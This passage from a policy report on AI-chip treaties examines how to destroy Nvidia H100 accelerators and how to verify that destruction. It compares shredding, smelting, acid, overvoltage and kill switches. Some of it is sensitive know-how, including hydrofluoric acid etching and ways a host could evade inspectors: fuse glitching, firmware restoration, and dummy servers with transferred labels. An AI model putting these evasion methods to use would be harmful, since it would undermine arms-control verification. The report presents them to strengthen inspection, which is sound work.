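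A drill destroys only what is under the bit. The H100's logic die is about 28 millimeters on a side, and the middle of the nearest HBM stack is nearly 20 millimeters from the center of the die. A 10-millimeter hole through the center removes about a tenth of the logic die and misses the memory. Cracks could spread from the hole across the rest of the logic die but would stop at its edge, because the memory stacks are separate pieces of silicon. Destroying everything in an H100 by drilling takes at least six holes, one for the logic die and one for each stack. If the package has a metal lid, the operator also has to know where to drill.

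The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US standards institute's advice on wiping and destroying data storage, warns that bending a device, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may damage it only partly. In *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) examined the crash recorder of a Mercedes van after an electrical surge had blown visible holes in two of its chips. Some of the silicon had evaporated, at an estimated temperature of more than 3,000 °C, and molten gold from a connecting wire had filled the cavity. The memory cells were only a few hundred micrometers away, but the researchers read the charge in each cell with an electron microscope and recovered every bit. The chip no longer worked, and they had to load the data into a donor unit. The case therefore doesn't suggest that anyone could revive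 a dead accelerator, but it does show that a visible hole in a chip is poor evidence that the silicon next to it was destroyed.

A hydraulic press acts on the whole package at once. Silicon withstands uniform pressure well but breaks easily when bent, so a flat press on a flat lid might crack some dies and leave others intact. Plates with teeth a few millimeters apart would work better because several teeth would press on each stack. However, the lid and substrate tend to hold the fragments of a crushed package in place, so an inspector can't tell which dies have cracked without opening the package.

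### Shredders and disintegrators

A shredder pulls material between two shafts of interlocking cutters. The cutters set the width of the pieces, and the length depends on how the material tears. SEM's *Catch-All Solutions and Unique Item Destruction*, a page from an American manufacturer of destruction equipment, describes a model that cuts hard drives into pieces 1.5 inches (38 millimeters) wide and solid-state drives into pieces of 0.375 inches (9.5 millimeters). An entire H100 logic die or several HBM stacks would fit in one of the larger pieces. The cutters would probably shatter most of the silicon anyway as they twisted the board, but this isn't guaranteed.

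The smaller size isn't much safer for memory. An HBM stack measures roughly 10 by 11 millimeters, so a 9.5-millimeter cutter might trim a thin strip from one side and leave the rest in one piece. The cut would sever wiring in every layer and almost certainly stop the stack from working, but half a millimeter is too small a margin to rely on when certifying permanent destruction.

SEM's *Hard Drives vs. SSDs* recommends a disintegrator for solid-state drives because shredding or crushing often leaves a drive partly intact. SEM sells disintegrators, but its mechanical argument is sound. Knives on a spinning rotor chop the material in a chamber with a perforated screen, and each piece stays in the chamber until it is small enough to fall through the holes.

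Oversized pieces can still get through the screen. Its holes limit a piece's size in only two dimensions, so a sliver 2 millimeters wide and 10 long can drop through end-on. A torn screen lets larger pieces out. Silicon is also harder than most steels and blunts the knives. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Destruction of data carriers* (2018), the international standard for this equipment, therefore has testers sample the output and check it with both sieves and optical measurement, which would catch slivers that a sieve misses.

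The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs its own tests and publishes a list of machines that pass. The NSA (2020) requires disintegrators to leave no piece with an edge longer than 2 millimeters. The machine has to run for an hour and destroy at least 100 assorted devices. It may jam up to three times, if the operator can clear each jam within five minutes. All the exhaust has to pass through a fine filter, because the devices get hot and give off toxic dust and gases as they break.

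A machine's place on the NSA's list is little evidence that it can destroy accelerators, because the agency tests only the types of device that the manufacturer claims it can destroy. The requirements include phones, solid-state drives and circuit boards, but not large processor modules with heavy cooling parts. Some manufacturers already advertise more types. Phiston's *MediaDice All Media Disintegrator* (2026) lists "AI Drives & Chips" among the media it accepts, alongside motherboards and network switches. It runs on an industrial three-phase supply. Destruct Data's smaller *Model 2* has a five-horsepower motor and a feed opening of 1.5 by 4.5 inches, which would admit a bare package but not a module with a tall air-cooled heat sink.

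A mill can grind the residue further. In a ball mill, for instance, a rotating drum full of steel or ceramic balls reduces brittle materials such as silicon and glass fiber to powder. Copper and solder are soft and tend to flatten into flakes, so a mill works best after a disintegrator has chopped the material and a separator has removed some of the metal.

### Furnaces

Ordinary solder melts at about 217 °C and silicon at 1,414 °C, and most fires burn at temperatures in between. Every package has already survived a factory soldering oven slightly hotter than 217 °C. A fire no hotter than that oven does little more than loosen the package from its board, as a repair shop does when removing one.

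The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) accepts incineration above 500 °C for solid-state devices. At that temperature the resin in the board, the package substrate and the underfill burns, leaving glass fiber, copper and silicon. The silicon dies come out as discolored plates, although NIST's draft defines incineration as burning the media "to ash". Burning away the underfill also removes one of the main obstacles to lifting a die off its interposer.

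An hour well above 500 °C should ruin both the logic and memory dies, so the plates would probably be useless. Chip factories generally keep a wafer below about 400 °C once it has its metal wiring, because more heat damages the wiring and the insulation around it, and memory cells are even more sensitive to heat. But the damage would be mostly invisible, and packages in the middle of a pile might never reach the temperature shown on the furnace's thermometer. An inspector would have to trust the temperature record or test the plates.

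Smelting destroys a chip's silicon by dissolving and oxidizing it. A copper smelter typically runs at 1,200 to 1,300 °C, which is too cool to melt pure silicon, but molten copper dissolves it. Oxygen in the furnace then turns the silicon into silica, which joins the slag, while copper and gold collect in the metal underneath. No trace of a circuit remains in the slag or the metal. This account is based on general metallurgy, not on a trial with accelerators. Silicon is less dense than both molten copper and slag, so a whole die might float, and a worker skimming the surface could remove it before it dissolved. Small fragments mixed through the load dissolve faster, which reduces this risk.

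### Acid

Acid can destroy a die, but it can also remove the packaging and leave the die intact. Fuming nitric acid and hot sulfuric acid dissolve plastic packaging but not silicon, and firms that repackage old military chips use similar chemistry to extract working dies. The acids that recyclers use to recover copper and gold don't dissolve silicon either.

Chemists usually dissolve silicon in a mixture of nitric acid, which oxidizes the surface, and hydrofluoric acid, which removes the oxide and exposes fresh silicon. A hot, strong alkali also works, but more slowly. At about a micrometer per minute, potassium hydroxide would take around six hours to dissolve a die 0.72 millimeters thick from both sides. The circuits occupy only a thin layer at one face, so a hydrofluoric mixture that reached that face would disable the die long before all the silicon dissolved.

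NIST's draft counts dissolving in acid as a form of disintegration, but the method is awkward for a treaty. A lid or a patch of unburned resin can shield a die, and the acid weakens as it reacts. Hydrofluoric acid soaks through skin and can kill, so the inspector has to stand well back from a closed tank. The inspector also needs some way to check what is in the tank, because two clear liquids can have opposite effects on a package.

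### Rules for protecting stored data

The existing rules for solid-state media would be the obvious starting point for an annex, but their purpose is to stop anyone from reading the data.

The US standards agency NIST issued the second revision of its guidelines, Special Publication 800-88, in September 2025. According to NIST, the final version drops almost all its own descriptions of techniques and recommends that organizations follow IEEE 2883, the NSA's specifications or another standard they have approved. IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering society IEEE, permits three ways to destroy a device: disintegration, incineration and melting. Suhler (2023, *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*) explains that IEEE wrote it partly because some earlier standards had no mandatory requirements, which made claims of compliance meaningless. A 2025 companion standard, IEEE 2883.1, gives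 advice on when to use each method but adds no new ones, according to BitRaser, which sells erasure software.

IEEE's list omits shredding and pulverizing, as the storage reseller Horizon Technology points out. NIST's draft gives a reason to avoid both for all but the least sensitive data. Storage devices now pack more data into each square millimeter, and some contain harder materials, so a small fragment can hold a lot of data and a machine may not make it small enough. NIST defines disintegration as reducing media to parts or particles so small that almost nothing is recognizable, and pulverizing as grinding media to powder. A machine with a 2-millimeter screen could fit either definition, or count as shredding, so a treaty annex would do better to specify the condition of the residue than the name of the process.

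ISO/IEC 21964, which grew out of the German standard DIN 66399, does specify the condition of the residue. It grades the destruction of electronic media from E-1 to E-7. According to Falcone's *Electronic Data (E)*, E-1 requires only that the device be mechanically or electronically inoperable. The standard limits the area of the pieces from E-3 upward, with a maximum of 160 square millimeters at that grade and 0.5 at E-7. SEM's *DIN 66399 Globally Standardized to ISO/IEC 21964* confirms that the international version kept the German limits. These area limits are not equivalent to the NSA's limit on edge length. Phiston rates its 2-millimeter screen at E-6, which allows 1 square millimeter, although a 2-millimeter square has an area of 4 square millimeters. The rating presumably relies on most pieces being much smaller than the holes.

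Australia has been more lenient. Its government security manual, as reproduced in ismcontrol's *ISM-0368*, set a limit of 9 millimeters in March 2022, even for top-secret media.

Data sanitization rules can be too weak for an agreement to destroy chips, even when they protect data perfectly. HBM is a form of DRAM, which loses its contents without power. The NSA manual allows staff to sanitize DRAM by disconnecting it from all power, including any backup battery, and waiting 60 minutes. A host could therefore unplug an H100 for an hour and meet the NSA's rule for its HBM, which would still be usable. According to the manual's glossary, sanitization leaves a device inoperable, but cutting power to DRAM doesn't do that.

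Destroying a chip's data and destroying its function are separate aims, and a method can achieve either one alone. The memory chip in the van's crash recorder, for example, had stopped working, but an outsider could still read everything on it.

Under NIST's definition of "destroy", the best laboratory techniques cannot recover the data, and the device can never store data again. NIST assumes that a nation-state has those techniques, and a treaty's drafters would have to assume the same of the host. The second condition is the closest match to what an agreement needs. An annex could keep that condition and widen it to require that no logic die can compute again and no HBM stack can store data again.

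### Cutting up an H100

Nvidia says the H100's logic die measures 814 square millimeters and has about 80 billion transistors. Cutting the die into squares 2 millimeters on a side would produce about 200 pieces with roughly 390 million transistors each. Intel's first Core 2 Duo desktop processors, released in 2006, had about 290 million, so the transistor count of a piece alone doesn't rule out useful computation.

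A laboratory might be able to power a square piece. The logic die receives electricity through tens of thousands of contacts spread across its face, and the piece would keep a hundred or more of them. The piece could by chance also contain a complete processor block. The die's 144 blocks share its 814 square millimeters with cache and other circuits, so each block takes up less than 5.7 square millimeters and perhaps only 3.

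The block would not work, however, because its instructions, data and timing signal come from other parts of the die along internal wires, most of them much less than a micrometer wide. Thousands of these wires would end at the cut edges, far too many to repair one at a time with an ion beam. The knives would also smear metal across the edges and probably short the power supply to ground. Rejoining neighboring squares would be harder still, because the severed wires would have to line up in more than a dozen layers, and the cut would have destroyed the silicon between the squares.

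Even a revived block would be of little use. It would do 1/132 of the H100's work, about 7.5 trillion operations per second, so a salvager would need 132 of them, plus memory and a network to join them, to replace one accelerator. Fragments of 2 millimeters are therefore well below the size needed to destroy computing function.

By the same arithmetic, an HBM stack of about 110 square millimeters makes only about 27 squares, each with a slice of the base die and every memory die above it. Each square from a 16-gigabyte stack would hold about 0.6 gigabytes of memory cells, but none would be usable as memory. The vertical connections run through a band in the middle of the stack, so most squares would have none. Squares from the band would keep some connections but lose much of the circuitry that selects and refreshes the cells. If the layers separated, each square would become nine loose flakes,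 which would be even less useful.

Looser size limits fail for memory before they fail for logic, because a memory stack is much smaller than the logic die. The table assumes the largest square or area that each rule allows.

| Rule | Largest area of a piece | Fewest pieces per H100 logic die | Transistors in the largest piece | Could a whole HBM stack pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-3 | 160 mm² | 6 | 16 billion | Yes |
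| Australia, 9 mm | 81 mm² | 11 | 8 billion | No, but most of one could |
| E-4 | 30 mm² | 28 | 2.9 billion | No |
| E-5 | 10 mm² | 82 | 980 million | No |
| NSA, 2 mm | 4 mm² | 204 | 390 million | No |
| E-6 | 1 mm² | 814 | 98 million | No |
| E-7 | 0.5 mm² | 1,628 | 49 million | No |

A company could comply with E-3 and still deliver a bin full of intact HBM stacks. Under E-4, every stack has to be in at least four pieces. The 2-millimeter limit is stricter than preventing salvage requires, but it means that an inspector who finds one piece 5 millimeters across knows the screen has failed, long before a whole stack could get through.

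### What a microscope could still read

Fragments that can't compute may still reveal how the host designs and makes its chips. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on reverse engineering, describes the usual method. Analysts remove the package, strip the die layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Each image covers only a small area, so software stitches the images together. It then identifies the wires and transistors and reconstructs the circuit.

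A 2-millimeter square is very large compared with the area one image covers. If each image were 20 micrometers on a side (an assumed figure), one layer of the square would need 10,000 images. Even if the knives ruined a tenth of a millimeter along every edge, about four-fifths of the square would still be readable. An analyst wouldn't have to reassemble the whole die, because its processor blocks are largely copies of one another. Squares from different blocks, or from the same place on many H100s, would show overlapping parts of the design and could together show one complete block. Memory is even more repetitive, so a single fragment of an HBM layer shows the cell that the manufacturer repeats billions of times.

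Manufacturing secrets survive in much smaller pieces. *CRESS* (2026), which models attacks on hardware designs, notes that cutting a die to expose its cross-section reveals the process generation, the materials and the dimensions of the structures. This requires only a sliver, since at the H100's density of 98 million transistors per square millimeter, a grain a tenth of a millimeter across has about a million transistors and one 10 micrometers across has nearly 10,000. So probably no machine can practically produce fragments small enough to hide the manufacturing process. Fine milling would make the circuit layout very hard to reconstruct, but only dissolving or smelting the silicon removes the evidence of how it was made.

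A rival learns little from the fragments of an H100, because it can buy a whole one and take it apart. Fragments would reveal more about an accelerator that its maker has never sold and uses only in its own data centers.

### The order of work

Feeding whole modules into an industrial shredder is simple. The inspector can read a serial number and watch the complete unit go in, and nobody handles a loose package. But the module and its heat sink weigh far more than the silicon that has to break. In an H100, the logic die and HBM together weigh a little over 2 grams, if the logic die is about as thick as the HBM stacks beside it. The extra metal wears out the shredder's knives, can shield a package from them and makes jams more likely. Jams are also a security problem, because someone has to open the machine and remove half-cut hardware by hand.

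Removing the heat sink first is therefore worthwhile, because it usually takes little more than a screwdriver and doesn't make the module easier to salvage. Similarly, the NSA's requirements for storage devices let manufacturers specify that operators first remove parts such as batteries and screens.

Removing the package from its board is much riskier, because it is also the first step in salvage. If a technician desolders the package to make shredding easier, a working package small enough to fit in a pocket is then loose on the bench. A better way to reduce the bulk is to saw or shear the board around the package, leaving the package soldered to the piece that is cut out. That piece would fit into quite a small disintegrator, and the inspector would only have to follow one object from the saw to the feed slot.

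Disintegrating modules before sending them to a smelter keeps usable hardware from being stolen on the way. The furnace would completely destroy intact modules too, but it may be hundreds of miles away, and every intact package is worth stealing until it goes in. Nobody could turn the disintegrated fragments back into an accelerator. Shredding after smelting would add nothing, since the silicon would already be gone.

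The best sequence for preventing salvage is to remove the heat sink, cut out the piece of board holding the package, with the package still soldered on, and disintegrate that piece to 2 millimeters at the host's site, with no pause between steps. Workers should then mix the residue from many units, as the NSA manual recommends for data media, and send it to a smelter. The disintegrator provides almost all the protection against salvage. Smelting adds protection for chip designs and against future repair techniques, but it also destroys the evidence, so inspectors have to measure fragments and take any samples before the residue leaves for the furnace.

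The ratings below are judgments based on how an H100 is built and how each process behaves. "Design exposure" means how much someone could learn about the chip from the residue.

| Method | Permanence | Visibility to an inspector | Design exposure | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bending or snapping the board | Poor; package usually survives | Board damage obvious, dies hidden | Very high | Hand tools |
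| Drilling or punching | Good only with a hit on every die and stack | Holes obvious, nearby silicon hidden | Very high | Drill or punch, and a template for each package |
| Crushing | Uncertain with flat plates, better with teeth | Cracks hidden inside the package | High | Hydraulic press |
| Coarse shredding (10 to 40 mm) | Probable for logic, uncertain for HBM | Good; pieces are easy to examine | High | Industrial shredder |
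| Disintegration to 2 mm | Very high | Good; fragment size is measurable | Moderate to high | Disintegrator, 2 mm screen, filtered exhaust |
| Milling to powder | Very high | Moderate; powder is hard to identify | Low for layout, moderate for process | Disintegrator, then a mill with dust control |
| Incineration above 500 °C | Probably high, but untested on accelerators | Poor; dies may look whole | High | Incinerator with temperature records and gas cleaning |
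| Hydrofluoric and nitric acid | Complete if the silicon dissolves | Poor; closed tank | None once dissolved | Chemical plant with waste treatment |
| Smelting whole modules | Complete | Poor between loading dock and furnace | None after melting, very high before | Copper smelter and guarded transport |
| Disintegration, then smelting | Complete | Good for cutting, limited at the furnace | None after melting, moderate to high before | Disintegrator on site and access to a smelter |

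## Disabling chips electrically or with built-in destruction

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a host make its chips "permanently inoperable" instead of breaking them up. Electrical methods may be convenient because every installed accelerator already has a powerful supply. The host could overload the circuits, blow a fuse inside the chip, or erase the keys or software that the chip needs to start. Researchers have also built chips that shatter or corrode on command. Most of these methods would leave the HBM working, and a disabled but intact chip is much harder to check than a tray of fragments.

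### Excess voltage

A layer of insulation a few nanometers thick separates each transistor's gate, which does the switching, from the silicon underneath. Too much voltage breaks through the insulation and shorts the transistor. The extra current can also push metal atoms out of place in very narrow wires until a gap opens.

A University of Vermont circuit uses both effects on purpose. It derives an encryption key from tiny manufacturing differences between transistors, so every chip has a different key. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) reports that the circuit can destroy itself by putting 2.5 volts across transistors designed for less than 1 volt. In his 2025 dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, the circuit's developer, Hunt-Schroeder, reports measurements on test chips from three factory processes,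 including TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is newer than the one TSMC uses for the H100. He also suggests triggering the circuit when a chip is due for recycling, to disable its functions safely.

That is close to what a treaty needs, and the manufacturing technology is no obstacle. But the voltage reaches only the key circuit. On an accelerator, the processor blocks and all the HBM would survive, and the chip would stay unusable only if its designers had made it unable to run without the key. Hunt-Schroeder's *Self Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip*, from Marvell, describes a related circuit that instead lets the user cancel a compromised key, generate a new one and keep using the same chip.

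Overloading a whole accelerator would do more damage, but nobody seems to have published a trial. A hobbyist named Walker tried to build a flash drive that would destroy its own memory chip, and his attempts suggest that destroying a chip electrically is harder than it sounds. Hackaday's *Self Destructing USB Drive Releases the Magic Smoke* (2023) describes a version that fed 10 volts into a 3.3-volt supply line. Early attempts corrupted only some of the data. With more stored charge, the drive's controller burst, and the memory stayed unresponsive even after he replaced the controller. Hackaday's *Fail of the Week* (2023) reports that he couldn't repeat the result reliably. He then reversed the memory chip's power supply, which heated the chip to 167 °C but didn't reliably destroy it either.

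A manufacturer can presumably do better. Tom's Hardware's *This new SSD will literally self destruct* describes a drive from the Taiwanese company Team Group that burns out its memory chips with high voltage when the owner holds down a red button for more than ten seconds. The company's video shows smoke pouring off the drive. The company itself claims that nobody can recover the data.

An electrical overload may not destroy all of an accelerator's logic die. Regulators on the module's board convert the server's supply of roughly 50 volts to less than 1 volt for the die. Overloading the module's input would probably burn out the regulators, which a repair shop can replace, and leave the package containing the die undamaged. The operator would therefore have to connect to the lines between the regulators and the package. Even then, the first transistors to short would draw most of the current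 and pull the voltage down, which might protect the others. Keeping the voltage up would take a large power supply, since the die draws hundreds of amperes even in normal use.

HBM has its own power lines, the main one at about 1.1 volts in the H100's generation. A pulse on the logic die's power lines could therefore ruin the logic and leave every memory stack working. A pulse on the memory's data lines might damage only the base die. A pulse on the memory's power lines, which run all the way up the stack, has the best chance of damaging every layer. These are inferences from how a module is wired, and a few hundred scrap H100s would be enough to test them.

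### Fuses, keys and firmware

A one-time fuse is a tiny link on the chip that a strong current permanently breaks. Manufacturers already use fuses to switch off flawed processor blocks and to store keys. A designer could add a fuse that, once blown, stops the whole chip from starting. The rest of the package, including the logic and the HBM, would be undamaged.

A fuse is a poor substitute for destruction. An ion beam can rejoin a wire or two, which wouldn't repair a cracked die but might be enough to repair a blown fuse. Repairing thousands of chips this way would be slow and expensive. A cheaper attack is to disturb the power supply at the instant the chip reads its fuses, so that it misreads the blown one. Hackers have used similar tricks to get past the locks on game consoles. Scattering hundreds of fuses among the processor blocks would make both attacks much harder. But if the chip's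 designers work in the host's country, the host could find out where every fuse is and whether the design contains an override.

Erasing the firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip, is weaker still because it doesn't damage the hardware. On many boards the firmware sits in a small separate memory chip, and anyone with a copy can write it back. If the accelerator accepts only firmware with the maker's digital signature, erasure stops only people who can't get a signed copy. That might stop a smuggler, but it would hardly stop the United States from restarting Nvidia chips. Team Group's drive shows the difference between erasure and physical destruction, because holding the same red button for only five to ten seconds erases the data and leaves the drive ready for reuse.

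### Materials that shatter or corrode

The US military research agency DARPA paid for much of the early work on electronics that destroy themselves. Soldiers leave cheap radios and sensors on battlefields, where an enemy can reuse or study them. DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) announced a program to develop devices that disappear when no longer needed. The program's page, *Vanishing Programmable Resources*, set the goal of matching the performance of commercial electronics. Fortune (2015) put the program's budget at about $18 million.

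The best-known result came from PARC, Xerox's research center in California, where engineers built a circuit on Gorilla Glass, the toughened glass in phone screens. Chemical treatment puts the surface of the glass under strong compression, which makes it tough, but once the glass cracks, the stored energy breaks up the whole sheet. A small resistor triggered the break by heating the glass, according to IBTimes UK's *A computer chip that self-destructs in seconds*. At a DARPA event in September 2015, the chip broke into thousands of pieces. The Register's *This new new chip will self-destruct in less than 10 seconds* (2015) reports that DARPA gave $2 million for the research.

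Another PARC design, described in the patent *Transient electronic device with ion-exchanged glass treated interposer* (Limb and Whiting, 2017), comes closer to an accelerator. It puts an ordinary silicon die on a glass interposer 0.1 to 0.3 millimeters thick. When the glass shatters, the cracks are supposed to spread up into the die and reduce both to particles no more than 0.1 millimeters across, far smaller than the NSA's 2-millimeter limit. The patent doesn't show that the design works on a die the size of an H100's.

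The design also depends on a very firm bond between die and glass, and the inventors suggest grinding the die thin to make sure it breaks. An H100 has solder bumps and resin between its logic die and its interposer, which might absorb some of the shock. HBM would be harder to break because the cracks would have to cross a soft layer between each memory die and the next, so the upper memory dies could stay whole even if the logic die turned to powder.

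Other groups have used corrosion. *Thermally Triggered Degradation of Transient Electronic Devices* (Park, 2015) describes a wax coating that contains droplets of acid. A wirelessly powered heater melts the wax, and the acid corrodes the circuit. *Materials and wireless microfluidic systems for electronics* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues) reports destroying conventional microelectronics by sending etching chemicals through tiny channels. Acid would not easily reach the copper wires in an accelerator because they are sealed under silicon and resin, and each HBM stack would need its own dose.

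The newest of these devices is also very different from data center hardware. *Stretchable and Biodegradable Thermally Expandable Composites with Microfluidics* (Eom, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubbery film mixed with gas-filled plastic beads. At about 85 °C, the beads swell to around 60 times their volume and the film becomes up to five times thicker. The expansion tore apart an array of transistors on top of the film. In a second version, it pushed a copper etchant through channels to cut off miniature lights one by one. A team at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, had demonstrated destruction by an expanding polymer in 2017.

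A film like the one in the 2025 device couldn't crack an accelerator. The device's film pushed with at most about 0.6 newtons of force, roughly the weight of an egg. Its silicon was 300 nanometers thick, and an H100's logic die is about 2,400 times thicker, if it is as thick as the HBM stacks beside it.

All these materials have to be added during manufacture, so they can't help with the millions of accelerators already in use. DARPA's purpose also differed from a treaty's. *Transient electronics based on frangible stress-engineered glass substrates* (Chua, Limb and colleagues, 2017) describes dispersing the fragments over a large area, whereas an inspector would much rather have them all in one place.

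### Destroyed, locked or pretending

If an accelerator doesn't turn on when an inspector tests it after the host has disabled it, the silicon may be ruined. But the chip may instead be intact and locked because of a blown fuse or missing firmware, or the host may have faked the failure, perhaps by tampering with the board. The H200 that a technician revived by disconnecting one resistor shows that a dead module may need only a small repair to work again.

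When a phone stops working, the chips that store and decrypt its data are often still good, and forensic laboratories can use them to recover the data. *Forensic recovery via chip transplantation in Samsung smartphones* (2025) describes moving these chips from a wrecked phone into a working phone of the same model, a procedure that can damage the data.

A power-on test can therefore prove that an accelerator works, but not that it is dead. More careful electrical tests have a similar limit. An inspector could measure the resistance between power and ground, or check how current through each contact changes with voltage. A short circuit would be consistent with overvoltage damage, but it could also come from a speck of solder the host added, or from damage to one block that left the other 143 intact. Many chips also have a test port that may respond even when the main processor won't start.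 A response would reveal that a chip was only locked, but no response could mean either that the chip is dead or that the port is disabled.

X-rays can show whether all the HBM stacks are present and whether solder has melted, but they can't show a hole in insulation a few nanometers thick. A package destroyed by overvoltage may therefore look undamaged.

An electron microscope can distinguish transistors with broken insulation from intact ones, but only after a laboratory has opened the package and stripped the die down to the right layer. This ruins the chip, so inspectors would examine only a random sample. A sample is most informative when the destruction process affects every chip in the same way. If overvoltage affects accelerators as erratically as it affected Walker's flash drives, a sample of overvolted chips would be weaker evidence about the rest of the batch than a sample of shredded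 chips would be.

Inspectors would probably get better evidence by monitoring the pulse than by examining the chip afterward. They could bring their own pulse generator and record the voltage and current at the package. A chip that received a known amount of energy and then shorted is more likely to be damaged than one that merely fails to start. The recording still wouldn't show how far the damage spread or whether the HBM survived. Physically destroying the chips later avoids these uncertainties, because once every die is in fragments, it no longer matters whether the chip was dead, locked or made to appear dead.

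### A first step before shredding

Electrical disabling could still be useful as an interim step that doesn't count as destruction. A host with hundreds of thousands of accelerators might need weeks or longer to shred them, and until then each one is worth stealing. An overvoltage pulse, applied while the module is still in its server or on a bench beside it, would make theft less attractive. If the host abandoned the agreement halfway through, the accelerators not yet shredded would also no longer be a ready-made stockpile. Both benefits are smaller if the pulse leaves the HBM intact.

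Disabling an accelerator early also makes it harder for the inspector to rule out a dummy, because a dead accelerator cannot run the demanding calculation that would show it is genuine. The inspector should therefore run that test first, then watch the pulse, and keep the module under seal until it reaches the shredder. Under the rule in the treaty drafts, the module would count as functional the whole time.

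Some advocates of a halt on AI development would prefer chips that can be switched back on. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list chip kill switches among the controls that authorities could apply at data centers, and say that a halt should be reversible once safety is assured. They see no technological hurdles to data-center controls, although that assessment covers several measures besides kill switches. They give controls built into chips their lowest rating, which is for technology without a working prototype. A reversible switch may suit a pause, but it can't satisfy a requirement for permanent destruction.

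### The dispute over kill switches

A destruction mechanism built into every accelerator could go off by accident or on an enemy's command at any time while the accelerators are in use, whereas a pulse from outside equipment endangers only the chip connected to it.

Most designs trigger the mechanism when a sensor detects tampering. The Vermont circuit could destroy itself if someone interfered with a metal case around the chip, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses an enclosure that would destroy an AI chip if it detected tampering, to protect a security processor that monitors the chip's work. Such sensors make mistakes. Moore describes a Columbia University circuit that detects a probe touching the wires between a processor and its memory. An early version raised false alarms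 when hot and missed real attacks when cold, until the team added a temperature sensor. A false alarm that only turns on encryption does little harm, but one that destroys an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars. The expanding film's 85 °C trigger would be worse, because an accelerator under heavy load can get about that hot.

In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips have no kill switches and should never have any (NVIDIA, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*). A US lawmaker had proposed location checks and startup restrictions for AI chips (TweakTown, *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*), and a Chinese regulator had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia argued that a hardwired switch is a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find, in processors that also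 run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because that feature is optional software under the owner's control.

Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip that had built-in access for the authorities and that researchers found to have serious flaws. The parallel is imperfect because the Clipper Chip exposed messages and didn't disable anything. Nvidia also had a motive to reassure customers in both countries, but its security argument doesn't depend on that motive. The argument is strongest against a permanent kill command, because one forged message could destroy a country's accelerators.

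Aarne and Petrie (2025), who support built-in controls, warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that one bloc of countries might exploit a deliberate flaw in a licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips, and that hidden weaknesses may be harder to spot in physical defenses than in encryption. One remedy they propose is to give each accelerator two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the accelerator if the two disagree. This makes sabotage harder, but if disagreement destroyed the accelerator instead of locking it, a random fault in either processor would be enough to ruin it.

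Nvidia's objection applies much less to a pulse that the host delivers on site with an inspector present. That procedure needs no hidden circuit, remote command, or additions to chips that stay in service. The equipment must reach the power lines of both the logic die and the HBM, and each module design would probably need its own connector.

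## Checking that the declared chips are the ones destroyed

Every method of destruction works only on the hardware that the host hands over, and a host that wants to keep its accelerators could hand over something else. The simplest substitute is a dummy, such as a heat sink bolted to a bare circuit board. A more convincing dummy would also include a chip package with blank silicon inside. The host could also relabel older accelerators as newer ones, submit modules that had already failed, or remove the HBM from working modules and submit the rest.

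If the inspector doesn't notice that other chips were substituted, the host is better off than if it had hidden the accelerators from the start, because the register now lists them as destroyed and nobody will look for them. The inspector also gets only one chance to check, because fragments can't be switched on, whereas an auditor with doubts about a data center can come back next month.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

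A recent US criminal case involves large-scale substitution. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone, without the export license that their Nvidia chips required.

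The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking replica servers, and Super Micro's own compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared that December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, then repacked them in the manufacturer's packaging. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-center space.

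Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant. The account of the dummies therefore remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

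If the account is accurate, the fraud required almost no knowledge of chips, because the auditors counted boxes and read labels. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) called the site a "Potemkin warehouse" that the company's compliance staff apparently failed to detect. The Justice Department's published pictures of the relabeling come from surveillance cameras. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampering on labels, and confirm that the equipment runs. The advice about credentials reflects an allegation that Sun posed as a law-firm assistant during the inspection.

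A state would be a much more capable forger than a few brokers, since it could print authentic labels and have its own chip packagers build the dummies. But a treaty inspector at a destruction site could test the equipment more thoroughly than the warehouse auditors, who had to leave it fit for use. The inspector can open a module, run it under heavy load or cut it up, because it will be shredded anyway.

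### From the label to a working calculation

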